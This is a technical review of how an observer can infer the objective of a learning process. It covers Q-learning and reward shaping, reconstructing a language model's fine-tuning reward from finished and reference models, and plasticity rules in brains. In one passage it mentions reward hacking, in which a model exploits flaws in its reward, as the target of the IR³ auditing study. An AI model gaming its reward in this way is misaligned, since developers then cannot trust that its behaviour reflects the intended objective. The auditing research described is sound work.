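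The observer can infer more if the learner is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and its estimates of the action values converge to the true ones. When there is only one state, the observer can recover the reward by counting how often the learner takes each action, provided the sum of the rewards is known. With several states, the same approach recovers the optimal action values. An observer can likewise infer more from a finished agent whose errors follow a regular pattern, because those errors show how much worse the other actions are.

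### When learning does expose shaping

Developers introduced shaping to make agents learn faster, which would be pointless if it never changed how they learn. It does change the path of a learner that builds up estimates of value from experience. A *Q-learner* keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After a transition with reward r, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

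where the maximum is over actions in the next state. The quantity in square brackets is the error in the old estimate.

The robot in the corridor gets a reward of 1 for reaching the charger. We set the potential of each cell to its optimal value, which is 0.9 in A, 1 in B and 0 at the charger. The table shows the error at the first update for three learners.

| First transition | Original reward, table starts at 0 | Shaped reward, table starts at 0 | Original reward, table starts at Φ |
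|---|---|---|---|
| A, bump into the wall | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| B to the charger | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from a table of zeros, the robot learns nothing from the original reward until it reaches the charger, but with the shaped reward, a single bump into the wall makes it prefer stepping right. An observer who knew that the table started at zero could therefore distinguish the two rewards by watching the robot learn, but could not do so from a finished optimal policy.

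The last column covers the case where the observer doesn't know the starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with the shaped reward and starting values Q₀ changes its table by exactly the same amounts as a learner with the original reward and starting values Q₀ + Φ, if both have the same experiences. The shaped reward gives the first learner an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second learner gets the same amount from its table, where the estimates are higher by Φ(s′) for the next state and by Φ(s) for the current state.

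The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between values within a state, because adding Φ(s) to the value of every action in s leaves those differences unchanged. Wiewiora notes that almost all the usual rules work this way, including greedy, ε-greedy and Boltzmann selection. An observer who sees only behaviour therefore can't tell whether the potential was added to the reward or to the starting values, even by watching the whole learning process.

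*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because the two learners must receive the same sequence of samples. This requirement is less restrictive for identification, because at every point the two learners choose their next action with the same probabilities, so over many runs they produce the same sequences equally often. Other limits are more serious. Müller and Kudenko report that the equivalence fails if the potential changes during training, and that setting the starting values of a neural network can be difficult.

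Starting values can have a large effect on how fast a learner improves. Müller and Kudenko trained a Q-learner on a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal values as the potential. It quickly learned to reach the goal when its table started at 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when the table started at −1 or 1. An observer who assumed the wrong starting values could easily attribute such a difference to the reward.

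The same ambiguity affects policy gradient methods that use a learned value function V, or *critic*. Many of them estimate how good an action was from r + γV(s′) − V(s), which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) discusses. Shaping the reward changes this quantity exactly as adding Φ to the critic would. An observer can therefore detect shaping from such a learner's updates while the critic is inaccurate, but only if the observer knows the critic's values.

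An observer who can read a Q-learner's whole table and see its transitions can work out the reward from the updates, because only the reward r and the learning rate α are hidden. Suppose the estimated value of stepping from B to the charger goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. The first change gives αr = 0.5 and the second gives α(r − 0.5) = 0.25, so α = 0.5 and r = 1. Two updates identify both the learning rate and the reward for that transition, leaving no ambiguity from shaping or scale. This works because the entries in a Q-table are in the same units as the reward. It doesn't work with a policy's parameters, which have no fixed relation to the size of the reward.

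## Inferring a language model's training reward from the finished model

The methods in the last section require observing a learner while it improves, but outsiders rarely see a language model in training. At best they have the finished model and the *reference model* from which its last stage of training started, so they have to infer the reward from the difference between the two. Calculations below without a cited source are original to this report.

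### The log-ratio formula

When developers fine-tune a language model on a reward, the model produces answers y to prompts x, a reward r(x, y) scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward often comes from a second network that predicts human judgements, and its scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If π gives the probabilities of the model in training and π_ref those of the reference model, training maximizes, for each prompt,

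E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best model under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

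This optimum was already known when Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged it to express the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

An observer with both models and β can compute the first term. The second depends on the unknown reward, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal model unchanged, so the observer can identify the reward only up to such a function. Potential shaping reduces to this when the agent makes a single decision, the whole answer, and no further state follows.

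Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50 per cent, and the finished model gives them 80 and 20 per cent. The log-ratios are log 1.6 = 0.470 and log 0.4 = −0.916, which differ by 1.386. With β = 0.1, the first answer's reward is 0.139 higher than the second's. Rewards of 0.139 and 0 would produce the same finished model as rewards of 100.139 and 100. An observer can therefore compare the rewards of two poems written for the same prompt, but can't tell whether a good poem had a higher reward than a good proof written for a different prompt.

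This ambiguity is harmless for Rafailov and colleagues' own purpose. They train models on human choices between two answers to the same prompt, and f(x) cancels in every such comparison.

### An unknown penalty and unfinished training

If the observer doesn't know β, they can't determine the scale of the reward. The same shift from 50/50 to 80/20 implies a reward difference of 0.139 if β is 0.1 and 1.39 if β is 1. The observer also can't determine how much training raised the average reward, which is 0.042 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, in general, the gain at the optimum equals the penalty strength β times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

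The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum. If the true reward difference between two answers is 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal model would prefer the better answer by about 22,000 to 1. If the developers stopped training when the model preferred it by only 80 to 20, the formula would return 0.139, about a seventh of the true difference.

Stopping early can also distort comparisons between prompts. In a plain policy gradient with a separate parameter for each prompt, the log-odds of the better answer at first rise in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is that answer's probability. After one small update, the formula would therefore attribute a reward difference about 25 times as large to a prompt that starts at 50 per cent as to one that starts at 1 per cent, even if the true differences are equal. In controlled experiments, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of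 Language Models* (2026) shows that the success of training depends on the base model and the choice of prompts as well as the reward. An observer who attributes the whole change to the reward will mistake the effects of the model and prompts for effects of the reward.

The formula also doesn't show whether anyone used a reward at all. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) notes that every language model defines a reward through its log-probabilities. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses this idea to derive a reward from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which two companies pretrained separately. In theory, training Gemma on this reward would turn it into Llama, although neither company trained on it. Some of the reward's most extreme values belong to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, because the logarithm magnifies differences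 between tiny probabilities.

### Attempts to reconstruct a known reward

A few studies try to reconstruct the reward a language model was trained on, but most recent IRL work on language models has other aims. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), for example, learns a reward from demonstrations in order to train with it. The reconstruction studies fine-tune a model on a known reward, fit a new reward that scores the finished model's outputs above the reference model's, and compare the two rewards. The first three studies below come from one group at Imperial College London.

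Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The known reward was a toxicity classifier. The new reward was a linear function of the model's internal representation of a text. The researchers fitted it with 1,500 comments from a public data set, half of them toxic, and kept 500 for testing.

Their headline accuracy scores, measured against human labels, are 84 per cent for the smaller model's inferred reward and 89 per cent for the larger model's. By the end of fitting, both inferred rewards matched the labels better than the true reward did, which is good for a toxicity detector but shows that they differ from the true reward. In a direct comparison in an appendix, the larger model's inferred reward agreed with the true reward on only 72.0 per cent of test comments. A failed reward for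 the smaller model, which classified every comment as non-toxic, agreed on 64.2 per cent. The failed reward came from a training run that had hardly changed the model's toxicity, so the outputs contained little evidence of the true reward.

The same gap appears in individual comments. When Joselowitz and colleagues removed the insult from a rude message to a Wikipedia editor, the true reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13, but the reward inferred for the smaller model rose only from 1.37 to 1.39.

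Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight inferred rewards with similarly high accuracy but different priorities, some mainly penalizing toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. They call this non-identifiability "a strength", because the alternatives may reflect the variety of human preferences and a developer can choose among them. However, the eight rewards came from different stages of a single fitting run, so their differences need not reflect differences in what people prefer. Non-identifiability is also a weakness for an auditor trying to find the one reward used to train the model.

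*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) used four models of 135 million to 410 million parameters and 20,000 pairs of outputs for each, again with a toxicity classifier as the known reward. Its method, failure-aware IRL, gives extra weight to pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties, which the paper calls "failures". The method finds these pairs either from toxicity labels or from the small difference in inferred reward. Besides classification, the study measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards after adjusting for scale and an added constant. This distance, called STARC, is 0 for a perfect match and at most 2, and would be about 1.4 for unrelated scores with bell-shaped distributions.

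| Method, tested on Pythia-410M | Classification (F1, higher is better) | Distance from the true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures found from labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failures found from small differences | 0.802 | 0.822 |

In the paper's table, the inferred reward that classifies best is the furthest from the true reward, although it is described in the text as the closest. Patel and colleagues also trained a fresh model on each reward. The share of toxic outputs fell to about 6 per cent with failure-aware IRL, 9 per cent with standard IRL and 4 per cent with the true reward.

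They prove that stricter requirements on the failures shrink the set of acceptable rewards, and conclude that this reduces non-identifiability. For the version that requires a minimum margin between the two outputs in each pair, the theorem shows less than it seems to. If a reward satisfies a margin of 0.8 on every pair, doubling it satisfies a margin of 1.6. The stricter margin therefore excludes some rewards only because their scale is too small, and it doesn't rule out any ranking of outputs that was possible before. The method's penalty on large weights can make the margin affect which reward the algorithm picks, but that preference comes from the observer's choice of penalty.

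In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, and test the method on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The distribution narrowed as data arrived in five rounds. A model trained on the average reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive, broken-off text, while training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. The ambiguity left by limited data can therefore matter in practice. But the distribution covers only rewards that are linear in the chosen features, so it could narrow around a wrong answer if the true reward had another form.

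In all three studies, the inferred reward depends only on the output, not on the prompt, so any f(x) added to it must be a constant. This assumption suits a toxicity classifier, but it would be wrong for a reward that checks whether an answer fits its question.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) allow the reward to depend on the prompt. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models and collected about 50,000 contrasts between the finished and reference models. For each prompt, a network receives one answer from the finished model and four from the reference model, and learns to identify the finished model's answer. The network's ideal score is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities plus an unknown function of the prompt, so the method estimates Rafailov and colleagues' formula from samples, without access to those probabilities.

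The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89 for the five reward models, although the paper's introduction reports at least 0.89 for all of them. The two rewards agreed on which of two answers was better in 84 to 88 per cent of cases. Beigi and colleagues prove that their method identifies the reward only up to a function of the prompt. They say they don't need the exact training reward, only one that explains the change in behaviour, because their aim is to find and repair *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. Their derivation also drops β, so the inferred reward is on the scale of r/β, but this scaling doesn't affect the rank correlation.

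They then trained a new model from the same starting point on the inferred reward. It achieved 94 per cent of the original model's gain in true reward, and a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers 48 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean a tie. But its KL divergence from the original finished model was 0.024, compared with 0.046 for the reference model before any training, so training had closed only about half the gap. Models can evidently differ considerably while earning similar rewards and ratings, so neither score is a sensitive test of whether the observer has found the right reward.

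### What a good match shows

A high score in these studies shows that two rewards agree on outputs like those in the test. Suppose one reward penalizes insults and another penalizes swear words. If nearly every insult in the test set contains a swear word, the two will agree almost perfectly, and training on either will lower the toxicity that the test measures. But only the first penalizes a polite insult. Both models may have produced polite insults too rarely for the log-ratio to be reliable on them, and a fitted reward network has to extrapolate to score them.

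Training a new model on the inferred reward is a stronger test, because training pushes the model toward answers that the reward overrates. Bou and colleagues discovered the fault in their first-round reward this way. But a new model that starts from the same reference model, with the same prompts and penalty, will explore much the same answers as the original model. Success shows that the inferred reward can replace the original reward under those conditions. This is good evidence about differences between common answers to the same prompt, but it provides no evidence about f(x), because f(x) can't affect the result.

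### What a record of the updates would add

Even a few training checkpoints help separate the effect of the reward from what was already in the model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked language models what someone should say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. They used a psychological model of polite speech to infer how much weight each language model gave to being informative and to being kind. In eight training runs, these two weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the algorithm. An observer with only the finished model could easily mistake a preference that the base model already had for an effect of the training reward.

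A full record of updates can also reveal that training stopped early. Return to the two answers with a true reward difference of 1, β = 0.1 and a learning rate of η = 0.1, and let one parameter set the log-odds of the better answer. Each exact gradient update changes the log-odds by

η p(1 − p)[reward difference − β × (log-odds now − log-odds at the start)]

The update is 0.025 at 50/50 and about 0.0138 at 80/20. The penalty has no effect at the start, so an observer who knows η can divide 0.025 by 0.1 × 0.25 to get the true reward difference, 1, and then use the second update to get β = 0.1. An observer who doesn't know η can still use the ratio of the two updates to find that the reward difference is 10β, whereas they would have inferred 1.386β from the finished model alone. In a real network, updates for different prompts share parameters, so the observer would need to separate their effects,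 for instance by assuming known reward features, as Ramponi and colleagues do.

The updates don't determine f(x), because changing it, like shaping, leaves the average update unchanged. GRPO adds another ambiguity. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, so multiplying all the rewards for one prompt by 10 also leaves every update the same. Even with a complete record of the updates, an observer then can't tell whether rewards differed more between answers to one prompt than between answers to another.

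## Inferring the objective of learning in the brain

Nobody has the training code for a brain, whereas a company can read the code that trains its language model. Neuroscientists think animals learn largely by changing the strength of their *synapses*, the connections through which neurons excite or inhibit one another. This capacity for change is called *plasticity*. If the changes lower some objective, researchers have to infer it, usually without seeing the changes themselves. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, point out that researchers can observe every synapse in a simulated network throughout learning, while any one experiment on a brain reveals very little of what happens in a circuit. Calculations in this section without a cited source are original to this report.

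### One update, many objectives

Many models of plasticity only describe how synapses change. Bredenberg and Savin are concerned with *normative* models, which try to explain what the changes are for. Such a model proposes an objective L and then has to show that plasticity lowers it. If W is the list of synaptic strengths and ΔW a small update, this requires

∇L(W) · ΔW < 0

The dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Shoji and colleagues' theorem on steepest descent uses the same condition.

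This is a single inequality, however many synapses there are, so it excludes few objectives. An update that satisfies it for L also satisfies it for any objective with a similar gradient, and for many objectives with very different gradients. Bredenberg and Savin conclude that an update that lowers one objective also lowers infinitely many others, and that choosing one of them reflects "the predilections of the theorist, not the system".

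*Oja's rule*, a classic model of plasticity, shows how different two such objectives can be. Suppose a neuron receives inputs x₁ and x₂ through synapses of strength w₁ and w₂, and its response is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Under Oja's rule, synapse i changes in proportion to xᵢy − y²wᵢ. The first term is *Hebbian* plasticity, which strengthens a synapse when its input and the neuron are active together. The second term keeps the synapse from growing without limit. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variances 2 and 1, and the strengths are 0.3 and 0.4, the average changes are proportional to 0.498 and 0.264, so both synapses get stronger.

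Plasticity might tune the neuron to the most variable pattern in its input, in which case the objective is to raise the variance of y, divided by w₁² + w₂². Or it might make the inputs easy to reconstruct from the response, in which case the objective is to lower the reconstruction error, the average of (x₁ − w₁y)² + (x₂ − w₂y)². If the synapses change by a tenth of the amounts above, the normalized variance rises from 1.36 to 1.40 and the reconstruction error falls from 2.41 to 2.28, so the update fits both hypotheses. But steepest ascent on the normalized variance would weaken the second synapse, while steepest descent on the reconstruction error would strengthen it.

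The average update is not the gradient of any function, because its Jacobian is asymmetric. The effect of w₂ on the change in w₁ is −0.24, but the effect of w₁ on the change in w₂ is −0.48. The final strengths don't distinguish the two proposals either, because they settle at 1 and 0 (or −1 and 0), which is optimal under both.

Bredenberg and Savin say that one objective can "masquerade" as another in this way. For example, excitatory and inhibitory inputs to a neuron tend to balance, and some researchers have suggested that plasticity exists to preserve this balance. More recent theories treat the balance as a by-product of learning to predict sensory input.

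Bredenberg and Savin judge candidate objectives by how simple they are and how many phenomena they explain. They reject the objective "behave exactly as observed", which is uninformative because any system, even a bottle cap, trivially satisfies it. They also doubt that every kind of learning has a single objective. Different parts of the brain may have goals that only partly overlap, so a change that helps one part could harm another, as in games between networks that are each trained on their own loss.

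### A cost function derived from neural activity

Takuya Isomura, Karl Friston and their collaborators start from a much stronger assumption, the *free-energy principle*. It treats all perception, learning and action as ways of lowering one quantity. Let P be a *generative model*, a hypothesis about how hidden causes s produce sensory inputs o, and let Q be the organism's current beliefs about those causes. The *variational free energy* is

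F = E[log Q(s) − log P(o, s)]

with the average taken over Q. F is never below −log P(o), which measures how improbable the input is under the model, and it reaches that value when Q is the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes. Lowering F by adjusting Q is therefore a form of approximate Bayesian inference.

Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022), in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, derive a cost function from an equation for neural activity. In the simplest case, a neuron's firing level x, between 0 and 1, changes in proportion to

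−log[x/(1 − x)] + I

where I is the weighted input plus a threshold term. The neuron settles at x = 1/(1 + e^(−I)). If this motion is descent on a cost, integrating over x gives the cost:

L = x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x) − Ix + c

They then assume that the synapses descend the same cost, summed over time. This gives a plasticity rule with a Hebbian term and a term that stabilizes activity. They show that L matches F almost term by term for a generative model with hidden causes that are either on or off. Firing levels correspond to beliefs about the causes, synaptic strengths to beliefs about how causes produce inputs, and thresholds to prior beliefs.

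The activity equation alone does not determine how the synapses change, because c is constant only with respect to x and can depend on the synapses and the input. If c = 0 and the threshold is fixed, descent on L strengthens a synapse in proportion to its input times x, which is Hebbian. If c = log(1 + e^I), the neuron fires as before, but L is zero whenever the firing has settled, whatever the synaptic strengths are, so descent on L leaves the synapses unchanged. Isomura and colleagues treat the leftover function of the synapses as negligible over long periods. This assumption about learning leads to a biologically plausible rule, but a record of activity at fixed synaptic strengths could not confirm it.

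### What the complete class theorem fixes

Isomura and colleagues also appeal to the *complete class theorem* from statistics. A decision rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. As they state the theorem, for any admissible rule and cost function, some generative model with prior beliefs makes the decisions optimal by Bayesian standards. If a network minimizes a cost, one can therefore always describe it as performing Bayesian inference. But the theorem doesn't show that a given network minimizes a cost, and Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't specify the generative model.

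Suppose a fire alarm sounds whenever the evidence is at least twice as probable with a fire as without one. This is optimal if the prior odds of a fire, multiplied by the cost of a missed fire relative to a false alarm, equal one half. The odds could be 1 to 2 with equal costs, or 1 to 2,000 with a missed fire 1,000 times as costly. Some prior makes the alarm optimal for each ratio of costs, so we can't infer the costs from knowing only that the alarm is optimal for some prior. IRL has the same problem when an agent's beliefs and reward are both unknown.

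Isomura and colleagues get a specific generative model from the activity equation they assume and their decision to consider only models with binary causes, not from the theorem. They note that neurons with a different response curve would correspond to a different model.

### A test on cultured neurons

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) concede in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* that the free-energy principle can arguably describe any biological data. They therefore test whether the principle predicts how neurons will learn, rather than counting a successful description as evidence.

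The experimenters grew cortical cells from rat embryos on dishes with 64 electrodes and delivered pulses through 32 of them. Two hidden signals, each randomly on or off, determined the pulses. Half of the 32 electrodes followed the first signal 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent of the time, and the other half did the reverse. Each session had 256 patterns of pulses, one per second, followed by about four minutes of rest. Over 100 sessions, which took about 14 hours, many neurons came to respond selectively to one of the hidden signals, although every electrode carried a mixture of the two.

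The researchers fitted their model to the first 10 sessions and used it to predict the other 90. In 30 experiments on 21 untreated cultures, the predicted synaptic strengths differed from the estimated ones by less than 4 per cent, and the model predicted more than 80 per cent of the responses in the last session. In other cultures, a drug that raised the neurons' excitability and one that lowered it both impaired learning. Simulated networks showed similar impairments when the researchers changed the prior probability of a signal being on from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2.

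The figure of 4 per cent is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody measured the synapses. Isomura and colleagues calculated the "estimated" strengths from the neurons' firing, using a formula for the strengths at which the assumed plasticity rule settles, and they used the same formula for the predictions. The predicted responses are better evidence because they can be compared with recorded firing. But the researchers grouped neurons by their average preference over all 100 sessions, so data from the later sessions helped determine which responses the model had to predict. The drug results fit the theory, but many other theories would also predict that too much or too little excitability disrupts learning.

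Even a perfect prediction would support the plasticity rule more directly than the objective, because any other objective that led to the same rule would, with the same activity equation, have predicted the same responses.

### Identifying the learning rule

Other researchers ask what kind of procedure changes the synapses, rather than what its objective is. Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, studied this question with 1,056 artificial networks trained on image and speech tasks. They used four learning rules: Adam, gradient descent with momentum, feedback alignment and information alignment. The last two avoid a biologically implausible feature of ordinary gradient calculations, which send errors backwards through exact copies of the forward connections.

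For each network they recorded summary statistics during training, such as the median weight or the overall size of activity in a layer. They trained classifiers to identify the learning rule from these statistics, without giving them the loss or the network's architecture. The best classifier rarely made a mistake, and it did nearly as well on architectures that weren't in its training data. When classifiers erred, they mostly confused Adam with gradient descent with momentum. Noisy measurements of the activity of a few hundred units, taken at widely spaced points in training, could be enough to identify the learning rule.

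These results suggest that an observer can often recognize an optimizer without knowing the objective, but the two are not fully separable. The classifier had some of its lowest accuracies when it learned from networks trained on labelled examples and was tested on networks trained with a self-supervised loss, which uses no labels. It also had to learn from networks whose optimizer was known. Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, object that the brain's optimizer is what researchers are trying to find out.

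Portes and colleagues propose using a brain–machine interface, in which a computer translates an animal's neural activity into the movement of a cursor. The experimenters choose the translation, called the decoder, so they know exactly how each recorded neuron affects the cursor. If they change the decoder, the animal has to relearn the task. The study simulates such experiments with artificial networks that learn in one of two ways:

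- In supervised learning, the network uses the cursor's error and an internal estimate of how each neuron moves the cursor. This estimate is wrong after the decoder changes, which biases the updates in a predictable direction.
- In reinforcement learning, random variations in activity that precede a higher reward become more likely. This needs no internal estimate, and if the variations are equally strong in all directions, the average update follows the true gradient.

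Portes and colleagues predicted how activity should change under each rule and compared the predictions with the simulated recordings. The method identified the correct rule under a fairly wide range of conditions. It failed when a supervised learner's internal estimate was nearly accurate, and when strong feedback from the cursor dominated a reinforcement learner's activity. Both learners had the same objective, to bring the cursor close to its target. The method therefore infers the learning rule when the objective is known, which is the reverse of inferring a loss when the learner is known to use gradient descent.

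In *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024) infer the update rule itself. They write the change in a synapse as a weighted sum of products of the activity on either side of it, its current strength and, where relevant, a reward signal. They then find the weights that best reproduce the observed activity or behaviour. In a simulation, this method recovered Oja's rule from neural activity alone. They also applied it to 18 flies that chose between two odours with different chances of a reward. The model fitted the flies' choices better when it included a term for the synapse's current strength. The inferred coefficient of this term was negative, which suggests that these synapses decay and the flies gradually forget.

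As with weight decay in artificial networks, we can't tell from the flies' choices whether this decay is part of the objective, perhaps as a penalty for maintaining strong synapses, or part of the optimizer. The inference also depends on an assumed circuit, based on the region of the fly's brain where such learning takes place. In some of Mehta and colleagues' simulations, a model matched neural activity well but got the synaptic strengths wrong, which is another reason to be cautious about strengths estimated from firing.

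### One task, many plasticity rules

Knowing the objective would not reveal the rule either. In *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules*, Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for plasticity rules in simulated networks whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, as real neurons do. The networks had to respond more strongly to a familiar stimulus than to a new one. Each rule had six adjustable parameters, which the algorithm repeatedly varied, keeping the changes that improved performance.

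One search let only the connections between excitatory neurons change, and another only those from inhibitory to excitatory neurons. Both found rules that solved the task. A third search let both kinds of connection change and found a rule for the inhibitory connections that differed from the one that had worked alone. Confavreux and colleagues call such solutions "degenerate", meaning that different rules produce the same network behaviour. (Armstrong and Mindermann use the word differently, for decompositions that merely restate the behaviour.) An observer could tell the first two rules apart by seeing which connections change, but not by seeing that the network solved the task.

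Some searches with other combinations of connections also solved the task, but with activity patterns unlike those in real brains. So a rule can score well on a proposed objective and still be a poor model of the brain. Researchers who show that a plausible rule achieves an objective have shown that the brain could learn this way, but they need further evidence that it does.

The studies differ in what they infer and what they take as given:

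| Study | What it infers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Isomura and colleagues, on cultured neurons | A cost function and the synaptic changes that follow from it | The activity equation, and a cost shared by activity and synapses |
| Nayebi and colleagues | The optimizer | Four candidates, with labelled examples of each |
| Portes and colleagues | The optimizer | The objective, the decoder and two candidates |
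| Mehta and colleagues | The update rule | The circuit, and the quantities on which the rule can depend |
| Confavreux and colleagues | Update rules that would achieve an objective | The objective and the form of the rule |

Only the study of cultured neurons infers an objective, and it assumes most of the relation between objective and update. The methods for identifying learning rules need weaker assumptions about purpose, but even if they identified a rule exactly, researchers could still disagree about what it is for, as the two theorists do about Oja's rule.

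Portes and colleagues describe a proposal by Daniel Kepple and colleagues for inferring the objective itself. Kepple's group varied the order in which they trained simulated networks on a series of tasks, and found that networks with different objectives took different amounts of time to master the tasks. An experimenter could compare these times with an animal's, but the method assumes that the animal learns by supervised learning, so it also requires some prior knowledge of the optimizer.

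## Which ambiguities matter and which further observations remove them

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the observer will do with the inferred objective. Cao and colleagues cite a warning by the economist Robert Lucas that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so a model of the old rules can't predict the effects of the new policy. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial trades. To predict the tax's effect, an economist has to know what investors want as well as how they have traded. Calculations in this section without a cited source are original to this report.

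### Units and missing experiments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity in rewards that depend only on the state. One, which they call *representational*, is between behaviourally equivalent rewards, meaning rewards that have the same optimal policies in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the second list only changes the units and the zero point. Amin and Singh consider this ambiguity superficial, since such rewards are "simply different representations of the same incentives".

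The other kind is *experimental*, where the observed behaviour fits two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in other environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y on the way. An observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, it values y, and the observer can estimate how much from the distances.

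Amin and Singh also count the zero reward as a representational problem, because no experiment can rule it out. But it differs from a change of units, because an agent with zero reward has no preferences. Amin and Singh handle this case by requiring an algorithm to identify only non-constant rewards.

The additive constant in a loss is representational, since optimizers that use only gradients don't respond to it. A positive factor is harder to classify because its effect depends on whether the programmer adjusts the learning rate to match. Doubling the loss doubles the updates unless the programmer also halves the learning rate.

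### Whether an ambiguity matters for a purpose

Skalse and Abate give a test for whether ambiguity about the reward is tolerable for a given purpose. Let f map a reward to the behaviour the observer sees, and let g map it to whatever the observer wants to calculate. The ambiguity is tolerable if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

For the three standard behavioural models, the ambiguity is tolerable if the reward is used to compute an optimal policy in the same environment, but not if it is used in an environment with different transition probabilities or with a different discount factor (unless actions have no effect on what happens next). Skalse and Abate prove that after any such change, however small, some of the rewards compatible with any observed policy differ from each other as much as two rewards can in the new environment.

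Suppose an observer of a training process wants to predict the next update from parameters where they have already seen one. Every remaining candidate objective predicts this update correctly, because the observer kept only candidates that reproduce the observed updates. The observer doesn't need an objective for this prediction, since the update rule is enough.

Predicting a run with a different optimizer is harder. Four losses, each paired with its own optimizer, explained the rule θ′ = 0.9θ. The table shows where one step from θ = 1 leads for each loss if a programmer replaces its optimizer. Newton's method divides the slope by the second derivative.

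| Loss | Its own optimizer | Descent at rate 0.1 | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ²/2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| θ² | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| −θ²/2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| θ² + θ⁴ | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.57 |

Someone who plans to use plain descent at a rate of 0.1 has to know which loss is correct. With Newton's method, they can ignore the loss's scale and sign, because both cancel when the gradient is divided by the second derivative, but they still have to account for the θ⁴ term.

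If the observer wants to say what the process is for, the test doesn't apply until they specify what would follow from the answer. The answer might, for example, imply a ranking of parameter settings from best to worst. The losses θ²/2, θ² and θ² + θ⁴ all rank settings by their distance from zero, and so does −θ²/2 if the process raises it. But with a suitable variable learning rate, the updates also fit a loss of θ² to the right of zero and 100θ² to the left. This loss is 4 at θ = 2 and 100 at θ = −1, so it ranks 2 above −1. The other losses rank −1 above 2, so the updates don't determine how settings on opposite sides of zero compare.

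### Observing an agent in several environments

Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can build any environment can remove all the experimental ambiguity about an optimal agent with a state-only reward. The observer first finds the best state by letting the agent choose between pairs of states. One environment can test many separate pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state. In every other state, the agent chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The α at which the agent switches gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The observer can find this α for all states at once by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. With 1,000 states and an accuracy of one hundredth of the scale, this takes 10 experiments to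 find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to measure the other rewards, for a total of 27.

Few observers have such freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only place walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of the many combinations of maze and method they tried got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5.

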